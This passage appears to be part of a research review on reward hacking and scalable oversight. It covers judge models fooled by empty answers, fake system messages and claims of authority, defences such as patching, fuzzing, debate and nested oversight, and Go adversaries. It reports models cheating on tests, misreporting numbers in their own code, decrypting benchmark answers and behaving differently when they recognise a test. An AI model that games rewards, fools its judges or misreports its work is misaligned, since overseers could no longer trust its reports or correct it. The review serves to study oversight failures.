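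On peralice's wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan measured the same rate for both. Some of Fable's flagged runs at first looked like mistakes by the automatic grader because the model described its work so reassuringly, but it had misreported numbers in its own code. A person who trusted the model's description would have recorded a lower rate for Fable.

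Recognising a test can also lead to more cheating. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model worked out which benchmark it was facing and decrypted the answers. A reward-seeker could cheat less or more, depending on whether it thought the test was scoring its honesty or its answers.

Anthropic has some evidence that recognising a test had only a small effect on Mythos 5, whose behaviour generally changed little when researchers suppressed its internal signs of that recognition. The newer Mythos 5.2 recognises tests more often. In 43% of its audit transcripts, internal readouts suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic published these figures with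 little or no estimate of how much the recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

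## Defences and what they leave open

A defence can remove a whole class of flaws, so that no output exploiting them earns a reward, or it may just make the policy search longer for the next exploit. A low false positive rate on known exploits doesn't prove that a class of flaws is gone, because a policy in training may produce outputs nobody tested. The simplest defences repair an overseer one flaw at a time. Others change what a judge model reads or writes, and the most ambitious give a human judge help from other models.

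### Patching known flaws

After their policy collapsed into producing only opening phrases, Zhao and colleagues tried to train a judge that would reject them. They started with the 160,000 graded responses used to train Multi-sub RM. They sampled 20,000 of the questions, had a small OpenAI model answer each one step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each answer, which usually announces a solution without giving any of it. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as incorrect, added them to the original data and trained two judges, which they call Master Reward Models.

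The 7-billion-parameter version accepted the ten empty responses 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case. The 32-billion-parameter version accepted them 0.8% of the time on average and 5.4% in the worst case. Neither accepted any of them on the three mathematics benchmarks. None of the ten responses appeared among the added examples, so the judges had learned more than a list of banned phrases. The smaller judge was also about as accurate on real answers as Multi-sub RM (94.5% against 95.0%), so it wasn't just rejecting more answers of every kind.

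Most of this protection came from the original examples, since Multi-sub RM already accepted only 1.1% of the empty responses on average. The added sentences helped most on NaturalReasoning, where the acceptance rate fell from 5.2% to 0.7%.

Zhao and colleagues didn't train a policy against either judge. They tested only symbols and opening phrases, and suggest also studying phrases from later in a solution, such as a claim to have checked the answer. Good results on fixed strings don't guarantee that a judge will resist a policy trained against it, as the collapsed runs with General-Verifier showed.

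In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu and colleagues tested what a policy does after a patch. They repeated four of their training runs with a rule that rejected one pattern whatever the judge's verdict. In two runs they blocked the pattern the judge accepted most often. This did not change which pattern the policy exploited first, because the policy had been exploiting a different one. In the other two they blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited another one instead, only 10 steps later than in the original run in one case and 20 steps later in the other.

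Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the exploit with the highest exposure was a fake system message, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. Because the judge was already accepting 26% of all answers, the message had an average advantage of only about 0.09. The first exploit was instead a claim of authority, which ranked third by exposure but was accepted 61% of the time and had an advantage of about 0.80.

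When a judge had many flaws, blocking one string protected it only briefly. Broader patches have done better. A check on message style ended the hacking seen in *Gaia2*, and retraining on about 1,000 failures eventually stopped the Adv-RM attack.

### Finding flaws before training

Software engineers often test a program by *fuzzing* it, or feeding it large numbers of unusual or malformed inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to automatic checkers used as rewards. The method runs each test answer through two versions of a checker, one stricter than the other. Any answer that only the looser version accepts is a possible exploit.

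Ray wrote the loose checkers with deliberate but realistic bugs. The mathematics checker took the first number it found as the answer, and it accepted 83% of wrong outputs. The checker for tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to other software) looked only for the required fields and accepted 87%. The code checker accepted programs that merely printed the expected text, and it passed 56% of wrong outputs. The strict versions accepted none of the same wrong outputs.

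When the repairs for mathematics were added one at a time, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the false positive rate from 83% to 23%. Checking for contradictory answers made no difference, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the remaining errors.

Exploits of the loose checkers were also easy to find. A search that saw only the rewards found one within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials on mathematics, and within four attempts in all of them. A simple optimiser reached an average reward of 0.97 from the loose mathematics checker, but the strict checker accepted only 15% of the optimiser's answers. However, the search and the optimiser chose from fixed sets of answer templates. Ray trained no language model, so these figures don't show how quickly a real policy would find the bugs.

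Ray also tested existing software. Math-Verify, the rule-based checker that Huang and colleagues used in their training runs, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten mentioned the correct number without marking it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was a mistake depends on the format a trainer wants. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 test answers, compared with 90 for Math-Verify. A third program, which checks structured data, accepted none of its 80 wrong outputs because it couldn't parse any of them, so this result doesn't measure how well it would judge outputs it could parse.

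Repairing a rule-based checker can permanently remove a class of flaws. Once the code requires a marked final answer, no unmarked answer can pass. A judge model has no such line of code to correct. Fuzzing a judge model would also require a stricter reference for comparison, and people often use judge models because they don't have such a reference.

An exposure audit takes the policy into account as well. The audits for *Which Loopholes Get Found* took about 12 hours on a modest graphics processor, while a single training run took almost 5 hours on a much larger one. The paper also tested a refined score, which multiplies a pattern's propensity by its average advantage at the start of training instead of by its false positive rate. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, this score ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 99% of the time, compared with 97% for exposure. The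 improvement came mostly from easy problems, where a pattern can earn many rewards and still do worse than an honest attempt.

An audit can only measure patterns someone thought to look for, and it can miss rare ones. The researchers sampled 4,000 outputs from each policy. If a pattern appears once in 9,200 outputs, which was the combined rate of all 14 patterns in the original policy, a sample of that size has a 65% chance of missing it. Missing it hardly matters in a run of 300 steps, where a pattern had to start out far more common for training to amplify it, but it could matter in a run of 10,000 steps.

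### Judges that give only a verdict

Huang and colleagues got their most encouraging result with xVerify, a judge trained to output a verdict without written reasoning. They used its 3-billion-parameter version to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics, and again took GPT-4o's grades as a proxy for the true reward.

| Training step | Training reward | Reward using GPT-4o | Gap | Accuracy on 2024 competition problems |
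|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.433 | 0.432 | 0.001 | 6.9% |
| 250 | 0.508 | 0.505 | 0.004 | 15.2% |
| 450 | 0.524 | 0.523 | 0.001 | 19.3% |
| 550 | 0.556 | 0.553 | 0.003 | 21.7% |

The gap between the two rewards stayed below 0.004 at every reported step, and the policy was still improving at the end. With the reasoning judge the researchers had fine-tuned themselves, the rewards had separated after about 450 steps.

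The xVerify result comes from one run, which continued for only about 100 steps past the point where the other judge failed. As in the earlier runs, the judge received only answers that the rule-based checker had already rejected, so nobody has shown that it would avoid failure as the sole source of reward on these problems. xVerify was also larger and more accurate than the judge that failed, and those differences, rather than its lack of reasoning, may have protected it.

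*Which Loopholes Get Found* adds six runs in which a smaller version of xVerify was the only source of reward, and the policy never exploited it. The judge accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, so a pattern making up 4% of outputs would have earned about 0.04 rewards per step, roughly a fiftieth of the lowest rate at which any pattern spread.

Removing the written reasoning prevents a judge from being misled by its own explanation, but the judge can still give a bad verdict for other reasons, as the general-purpose judges that answered only yes or no often did.

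### More reasoning and more votes

The opposite approach is to have the judge reason at length, repeat the process several times and take a majority vote. If each of five independent verdicts accepts a wrong answer with probability *p*, the majority accepts it with probability

$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

The majority accepts the answer only 1.7% of the time when *p* is 12.8%, but 98.4% of the time when *p* is 87.6%. Voting makes a judge's occasional mistakes rarer and its frequent ones more frequent. This is Christiano's objection to relying on several copies of one overseer.

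Zhao and colleagues tested reasoning and voting only in combination, but the formula helps to separate their effects. On GSM8K, the combination raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B accepted empty responses from 12.8% to 87.6%. A vote among five independent samples can multiply the average acceptance rate by at most about 1.2, no matter how the rate varies between questions. With reasoning alone, the judge must therefore have accepted at least 73% of the empty responses, so the reasoning prompt caused most of the increase.

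Reasoning can help just as much. On AIME, the same combination cut the rate for Llama 3 8B from 82% to 8%. By the same argument, its individual reasoned verdicts can't have accepted more than about 23%, so reasoning accounts for most of the improvement too. But nobody can yet predict whether reasoning will help or hurt a particular judge. On GSM8K, the rate for the larger Llama 3 70B rose from 83% to 97%. These results are for fixed responses, and a policy trained against a reasoning judge could also search for text that misdirects the judge's reasoning.

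### Giving the judge less to read

Hiding the question worked better, at least in mathematics, where Qwen2.5-72B accepted almost none of the empty responses. On a second benchmark covering many subjects, its acceptance rate fell from 51% to 5%. But on NaturalReasoning it still accepted the single word "Solution" 62% of the time, so hiding the question seems to remove one class of mistake but not others.

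This resembles low-bandwidth oversight, where the overseer reads very little so that fewer attacks can reach it. Both methods give up some ability in exchange for safety.

Hiding the question from the judge doesn't prevent an attack in the response, because the policy can still write anything there. A closer parallel is to show the judge only the final answer. In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, the judge received the contents of the last box in the response, since a box is the usual way to mark a final result in mathematics. If there was no box, the judge received the last 1,000 characters instead, and all 14 patterns reached it that way.

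Rejecting any response without a box would have blocked this attack, although a policy might then learn to put "{" inside a box. Shortening the input further wouldn't help much, because a single character fooled several of these judges, and even the tightest limit Saunders considered for a low-bandwidth human overseer would let one through.

### Helping people check the work

Other defences aim to make human judgement more reliable. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used a *prover-verifier game* to train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether solutions to primary-school maths problems were correct. A larger model, the prover, earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role.

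Over repeated rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. Although the game involved no people, people with little time to check solutions also became more accurate on the helpful prover's, but less accurate on the sneaky prover's. Learning to convince a small model had taught the sneaky prover to write mistakes that people missed, much as optimising against a flawed reward model seems to have done in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The game also needs an answer key to assign its rewards, so using it on questions without one relies on what the models learned carrying over to those questions.

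A second kind of help is a model that points out possible mistakes. OpenAI researchers found in 2022 that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. In a 2024 study, OpenAI's critic model caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that weren't there. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. But a critic trained on human approval is itself a policy with a human overseer, so training may reward it for criticisms that merely sound convincing.

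Debate tries to keep such a critic honest by giving an opponent a reason to answer it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a program. One model writes the change, and a second model, the critic, claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one step, a call to an outside library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that a different version is installed. The judge then only has to check which version is installed, without understanding the whole program.

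### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater can defeat this method by splitting an easy question into very hard ones. Both sides may then know that the argument contains a mistake but be unable to find it. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues say arose naturally in early experiments with debate.

Suppose a number is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test can show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors, and finding them could take impractically long. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. It divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false, but the honest opponent has to choose which one to dispute. If the debater keeps splitting the disputed range into ten, an opponent who guesses has only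 a one in a thousand chance of choosing the false claim in all of the first three rounds.

One earlier solution made the debater write out the entire argument in a form that people could check, which gave up the efficiency of checking only a small part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead remove the opponent's task of finding the mistake. A *prover* splits a claim into parts, and an *estimator* assigns each part a probability. The prover then picks one part, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and defends that part in the next round. People judge only the smallest claims, at the end.

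In the example with the prime number, the estimator can answer that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a 90% chance of being true, yet together the estimates imply that the number isn't prime. The prover can't gain from its own confusion. Suppose it receives the difference between the truth (1 or 0) and the estimate whenever it calls an estimate too low. If it picks a claim at random, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. It could do better only by locating the false claim.

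An honest prover can still win, but only with a *stable* argument. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε. Suppose an argument concludes that most studies find that a drug works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. A chain of 100 steps that must all hold has a ρ of 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion false every time.

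The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct and no others are available, so it loses some right answers to avoid accepting wrong ones. In the checker experiments, rejecting right answers usually did less damage to training than accepting wrong ones.

The guarantee weakens quickly as arguments get deeper. For an argument with *d* levels below the main claim, an honest prover can count on an average payoff of at least

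$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

With ρ at 4 and five levels, this is 1/4,096. The estimator's errors must be smaller than that for the payoffs to separate honest provers from dishonest ones. The limit on the estimator's work grows with the square of the precision it needs, and about eightfold with each extra part in a split. The estimator's effort is comparable to the prover's in the complexity-theory sense, but it could still require a great deal of computation in practice.

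These results are mathematical, and no one trained a model to test them. The original version had a mistake in its main theorem, which the researchers corrected in July 2026 by changing the definition of stability. If the assumptions hold, a dishonest prover can no longer win by using obfuscated arguments. But the proofs also assume that people judge the smallest claims correctly. Christiano similarly hoped that the simplest questions in security amplification would be too simple to contain an attack. A short message that corrupts the judge would defeat this kind of debate as well.

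*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can disclose unwanted information through the transcript even when they follow the rules and tell the truth.

### Overseers in a chain

Debate helps a weak judge oversee a single stronger system. *Nested oversight* extends the idea by having a trusted model oversee a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often such a chain would succeed. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent, and measured how skill in each role changed with the models' general ability.

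Engels and colleagues measured general ability using Chatbot Arena's Elo ratings. They then used the fitted trends to calculate the chance that every step in a chain succeeds, choosing the number of steps that worked best for each game. The table gives their estimates for an opponent 400 Elo points above the first overseer, a gap at which the stronger player is expected to win ten times out of eleven.

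| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side after reading two debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group identify a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random, though it is much higher than the results for the others. The estimated success rates fall as the gap widens.

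The results of the individual games were less discouraging. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On another set, neither side improved much. In the code game, general ability helped attackers more than overseers, but mainly because stronger attackers wrote more faults that worked. Their working faults were no harder to detect than those of weaker attackers.

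Engels and colleagues calculated these figures without running a chain of overseers. The opponents were following instructions to deceive, but training might produce more skilful ones, or debaters that cooperate against the judge. The calculation also treats each step as independent, but in a real chain, a model that gets past its overseer becomes the next overseer and could approve successors with the same flaw.

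## What a fooled machine judge shows about a human overseer

Christiano worried about flaws in a person's judgement, but most of the exploits researchers have since recorded fooled machines. How much they support his prediction depends on what reward models and judge models have in common with human overseers. One argument that the evidence carries over to people is that human and machine overseers play the same role in training.

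### Why a helper becomes a target

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes plans for training safe AI in terms of a *main system*, which people will eventually use, and *helpers*, the models that train or check it. FAR.AI expects every helper to have exploitable flaws, so the danger depends on the main system's ability and incentive to find them. Its ability depends on its computing power and its information about the helper. Its incentive is strongest when the helper supplies the training signal, because exploiting the helper is then one way to earn reward.

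| Scheme | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a learned reward model, including RLHF | Medium | High | High |
| Help for human overseers, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplification and distillation by imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

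FAR.AI calls these ratings subjective but gives reasons for them. Debate and similar methods can stop a system from tricking a person, but not from finding inputs that fool both the person and the helper. Imitation is safer because training only pushes the model to match the examples, though this limits it to roughly human ability.

In the imitation version of Christiano's scheme, a model sends questions to copies of itself and has good reason to avoid questions that would make them fail. But it may also have detailed information about its own weaknesses, and one bad answer could spread to the other copies. Auditing tools provide no training signal, so the incentive to fool them is weaker. That incentive grows if developers respond to a failed audit by adjusting the training and trying again, because the system then gets several attempts to fool the tools.

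The two high-risk rows cover much of current practice. Since the essay appeared in 2023, companies such as NVIDIA and DeepSeek have used judge models for more of their grading, so a judge model's flaws can shape what the trained model learns, whether or not people share them. The table gives each scheme a fixed incentive, but the incentive also depends on the task, as the difference between hard and easy problems in *Which Loopholes Get Found* showed.

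### Mistakes that people don't make

No teacher would accept "{" as a way of writing 0.3, so when a judge model does, the error is evidence about language models but very weak evidence about people. FAR.AI concedes that most known adversarial examples look like incompetence.

The observed exploits were also milder than Christiano's attacks. The judge models gave wrong scores, but nothing suggests that they turned against the people using them. This is only weak evidence that judge models can't be turned against their users, because a judge that reads one answer and returns a verdict has almost no opportunity for sabotage.

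FAR.AI is mainly concerned that a well-meaning helper will give high scores to the wrong behaviour and so produce a misaligned main system. The collapsed training runs directly support this concern, although the policies they produced were useless rather than dangerous.

Wen and colleagues argue that exploiting an automatic reward is easier than exploiting people, but less harmful. They say it is easier partly because the policy never receives the human reward, and also because many automatic rewards have been very simple. For example, a model trained to write summaries that scored well on ROUGE, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, produced barely readable text. Such exploits are less harmful because people who recognise bad output can reject it.

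The point about simplicity is weaker for a judge with 72 billion parameters that accepts "Thought Process:" as an answer. People can only reject outputs they read, and they read a tiny fraction of the outputs in a large training run. Some exploits should also work on people, because reward models inherit flaws from their raters. A flaw in a reward model is therefore better evidence about people than a flaw in a judge that compares two numbers.

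### Pictures that mislead people and networks

Vision researchers have directly tested whether people and machines share flaws by slightly altering photographs so that neural networks misclassify them, then showing the photographs to people.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered pictures so that a group of ten networks mistook one thing for another, such as a cat for a dog. They showed people each picture for about a fifteenth of a second and asked which of the two things it was. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals.

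To check whether the alterations had simply made the pictures harder to see, the researchers added the same patterns upside down, which hardly affected the networks. People made more mistakes with the patterns the right way up than upside down, although the difference was clear only for pets and vegetables and was marginal for snakes and spiders. In another test, where neither available answer was correct, people favoured the one the alteration was meant to suggest.

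People generally weren't fooled when they had unlimited time. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. People may really be more robust when they have time, perhaps because the brain has feedback connections that these networks lack. Or people may still be very vulnerable, but to alterations that a search using these networks won't find.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the effect with brief viewing was moderately large, at 0.66 standard deviations. The numbers of participants exactly match those in the earlier study, so this is probably the same data and not an independent confirmation.

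Their new experiments gave people unlimited time to compare two versions of a picture and decide, for example, which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, participants chose the version that the networks favoured more often than chance, by about 3 to 7 percentage points. With the faintest alterations in one experiment, people chose that version on 52% of trials, compared with 85% for a network that the researchers hadn't used to design the alterations. The alterations therefore biased close comparisons, but when people simply had to name the object, they made few mistakes even with stronger alterations.

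Much larger effects are possible. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared picture alterations designed with ordinary neural networks and with networks hardened against small alterations. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. Alterations from the ordinary network barely affected their answers, but alterations of the same size from a hardened network led them to choose the wrong animal about 90% of the time. When the alterations were designed to make people see a particular animal, they chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Viewing times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

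An alteration this effective may have added real features of the new animal. If so, whether the answer is a mistake depends partly on how "mistake" is defined. The comparison between networks still matters for overseers. These experiments didn't test judges of text, but if those judges behave the same way as the networks, hardening one might remove the absurd exploits and leave more of those that also work on people.

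A person who can predict a machine's mistake would not necessarily make the same mistake. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) found that people can often guess how a network will label strange pictures. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) attributes much of this agreement between people and networks to educated guesses from features such as colour. When its experiments controlled for which pictures and answer options were used, agreement fell almost to chance.

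The image studies show that people and networks can share some flaws, but they are weak evidence about arguments in text. A rater can reread an answer, look up a quotation or run a program, while a viewer can't recheck a picture that vanishes after a fraction of a second. However, the researchers used networks to design the pictures. A search guided by people's responses might find stronger effects, and a policy trained on human ratings gets some of that guidance.

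Alignment researchers have disagreed about how well the comparison between people and neural networks holds. Wei Dai suggested that people may judge sensibly only within a small region of possible inputs, surrounded by many inputs they judge badly. Rohin Shah thought the analogy was weaker than it seems, because people can reason explicitly and so notice when a quick reaction is unreliable. Dai replied that intuition and reasoning can be wrong in the same direction, and that some arguments may be extremely persuasive but false. He gave cults and conspiracy theories as examples of people exploiting such weaknesses in one another.

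### Beating a player that beats everyone

A sufficiently capable overseer might not have such flaws. The board game Go is a favourable test of this idea, because the best Go programs play far better than any person and train against opponents that try to beat them.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs called *adversaries* solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The first adversary played a version of KataGo that doesn't look ahead, and tricked it into ending the game too early under computer scoring rules. Training this adversary took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then blocked the trick with a hand-written rule and trained again.

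The second adversary, trained with 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Yet this adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers learned the strategy from its games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

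KataGo looks ahead by applying its network to many possible continuations, which FAR.AI compares to amplification. Increasing the search from 4,096 positions per move to 10 million reduced the adversary's win rate only from 97% to 72%. Since the same network evaluates every position, a misjudgement can recur throughout the search. This is some evidence that many copies of a flawed judge would not reliably correct one another. It is weaker evidence about meta-execution, which would also divide the input so that no copy sees all of it.

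Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training games. The defended program never lost to the original adversary, but after more training, at 8% of the computing cost of the defence, the adversary won 92% of games.
- The researchers alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, then won 81% of games.
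- They built a Go program on a different kind of neural network. Ring attacks beat it too.

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring attack, which a person could handle as easily as the original. The defences had taught the programs to resist particular attacks without teaching them the general idea behind them.

So a system can be very skilled on average and still make gross errors on inputs chosen to cause them, which undermines the hope that better judges will automatically be safe. But the Go results don't show that people have comparable flaws, since human players could see the danger that KataGo missed. The adversaries also had advantages over an ordinary policy. They could query KataGo's network to predict its moves, and their training rewarded only winning. An ordinary policy starts with useful behaviors, and training often penalizes it for abandoning them.

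### An overseer that can answer "I don't know"

FAR.AI's conclusions started a dispute about how much damage a flawed reward model does. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that ordinary RLHF doesn't need a robust reward model. If a policy exploits the reward model, the bad outputs appear among those that people rate next, and the new ratings correct the flaw. The reward model only has to be accurate about what the current policy produces. Flaws would then increase the number of human ratings needed for training but do little lasting harm. Greenblatt acknowledged that this assumes the exploits don't fool the human raters too.

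Adam Gleave, who managed the Go project, largely agreed about ordinary RLHF but thought the number of extra ratings could be enormous. Suppose an exploit can vary in 20 ways, with two options for each. Twenty corrections might be enough if the reward model generalises well, but it could take about a million if each correction covers only one combination. The Go programs struggled with new versions of the same attack, which suggests good generalisation can't be assumed.

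They also disagreed about what happens in the meantime. Greenblatt expected an exploited reward model to produce a less useful policy, which companies would have strong commercial reasons to fix. Gleave worried that rewarding bad behaviour even temporarily might create a harmful tendency, and that later corrections might teach the policy to hide it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* suggests periodically returning the policy to an earlier version and retraining it with the current overseer, so that the overseer would only have to avoid falling for the same attack repeatedly.

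Greenblatt's argument has a problem when the work is too complex for people to rate, because nobody can supply the corrections. Gleave offered what he considered the best reply on Greenblatt's behalf, which is that an overseer could learn to copy human judgement where people can judge, and to answer "I don't know" to anything too hard or suspicious. Methods such as amplification could then handle the unanswered cases. Recognising an exploit is still difficult, but Gleave thought it might be a fair bit easier than judging every input correctly.

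Abstaining could help a lot early in training. Suppose an overseer abstains on 95% of the outputs that would otherwise fool it, and an abstention earns no reward. A pattern that would have earned 3.1 rewards per step now earns about 0.16, far below the level at which patterns spread in *Which Loopholes Get Found*. But training would favour any variant that the overseer failed to recognise, so the 95% would also have to hold for outputs that the policy hasn't produced yet. A fooled system may also show no sign of doubt, as when KataGo was nearly certain of winning games that it lost.

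### Exploits that nobody noticed

Researchers can report only the exploits they notice, and crude ones are easier to notice. After the policy's responses had shrunk to almost nothing, Zhao and colleagues found that their judge was accepting empty answers. An exploit that left the responses long, varied and plausible would have given them less reason to look.

Flaws can also survive years of use. After KataGo came out in 2019, many enthusiasts and professionals played against it or used it to analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited either flaw until their adversaries did. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the early-ending flaw may have lasted so long because it doesn't affect play under human rules, so people couldn't have used it to win.

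So the crudeness of known exploits says little about whether subtle ones exist. Suppose people notice each subtle exploit with a probability of 5%. If there are *n* of them, the chance that nobody has noticed any is

$$0.95^n$$

If there are ten subtle exploits, the chance of missing them all is about 60%, compared with 100% if there are none to find. A record containing only crude exploits is therefore weak evidence against ten subtle ones. It would be much stronger evidence against a hundred, because the chance of missing them all is only about 0.6%.

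A lack of known subtle exploits does not make it more likely that they exist. A good exploit and a real success would look the same to the overseer, so evidence for subtle exploits has to come from checking accepted outputs against something other than the overseer's verdict.

Some researchers have done this, including Zhang, who used larger test suites, and Wen and colleagues, who used answer keys. Such checks are hardest on open-ended work, where trainers also depend most on judgement.

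Wang and colleagues recommend training adversaries to search for hidden flaws. To do this with human judges, researchers would reward a model for winning approval of answers they know are wrong, then measure how far approval rises. OpenAI's game trained its sneaky prover in nearly this way, but the rewards came from a small model, and the people who later checked the prover's solutions had little time. A search aimed at careful people with plenty of time would test Christiano's prediction much more directly.
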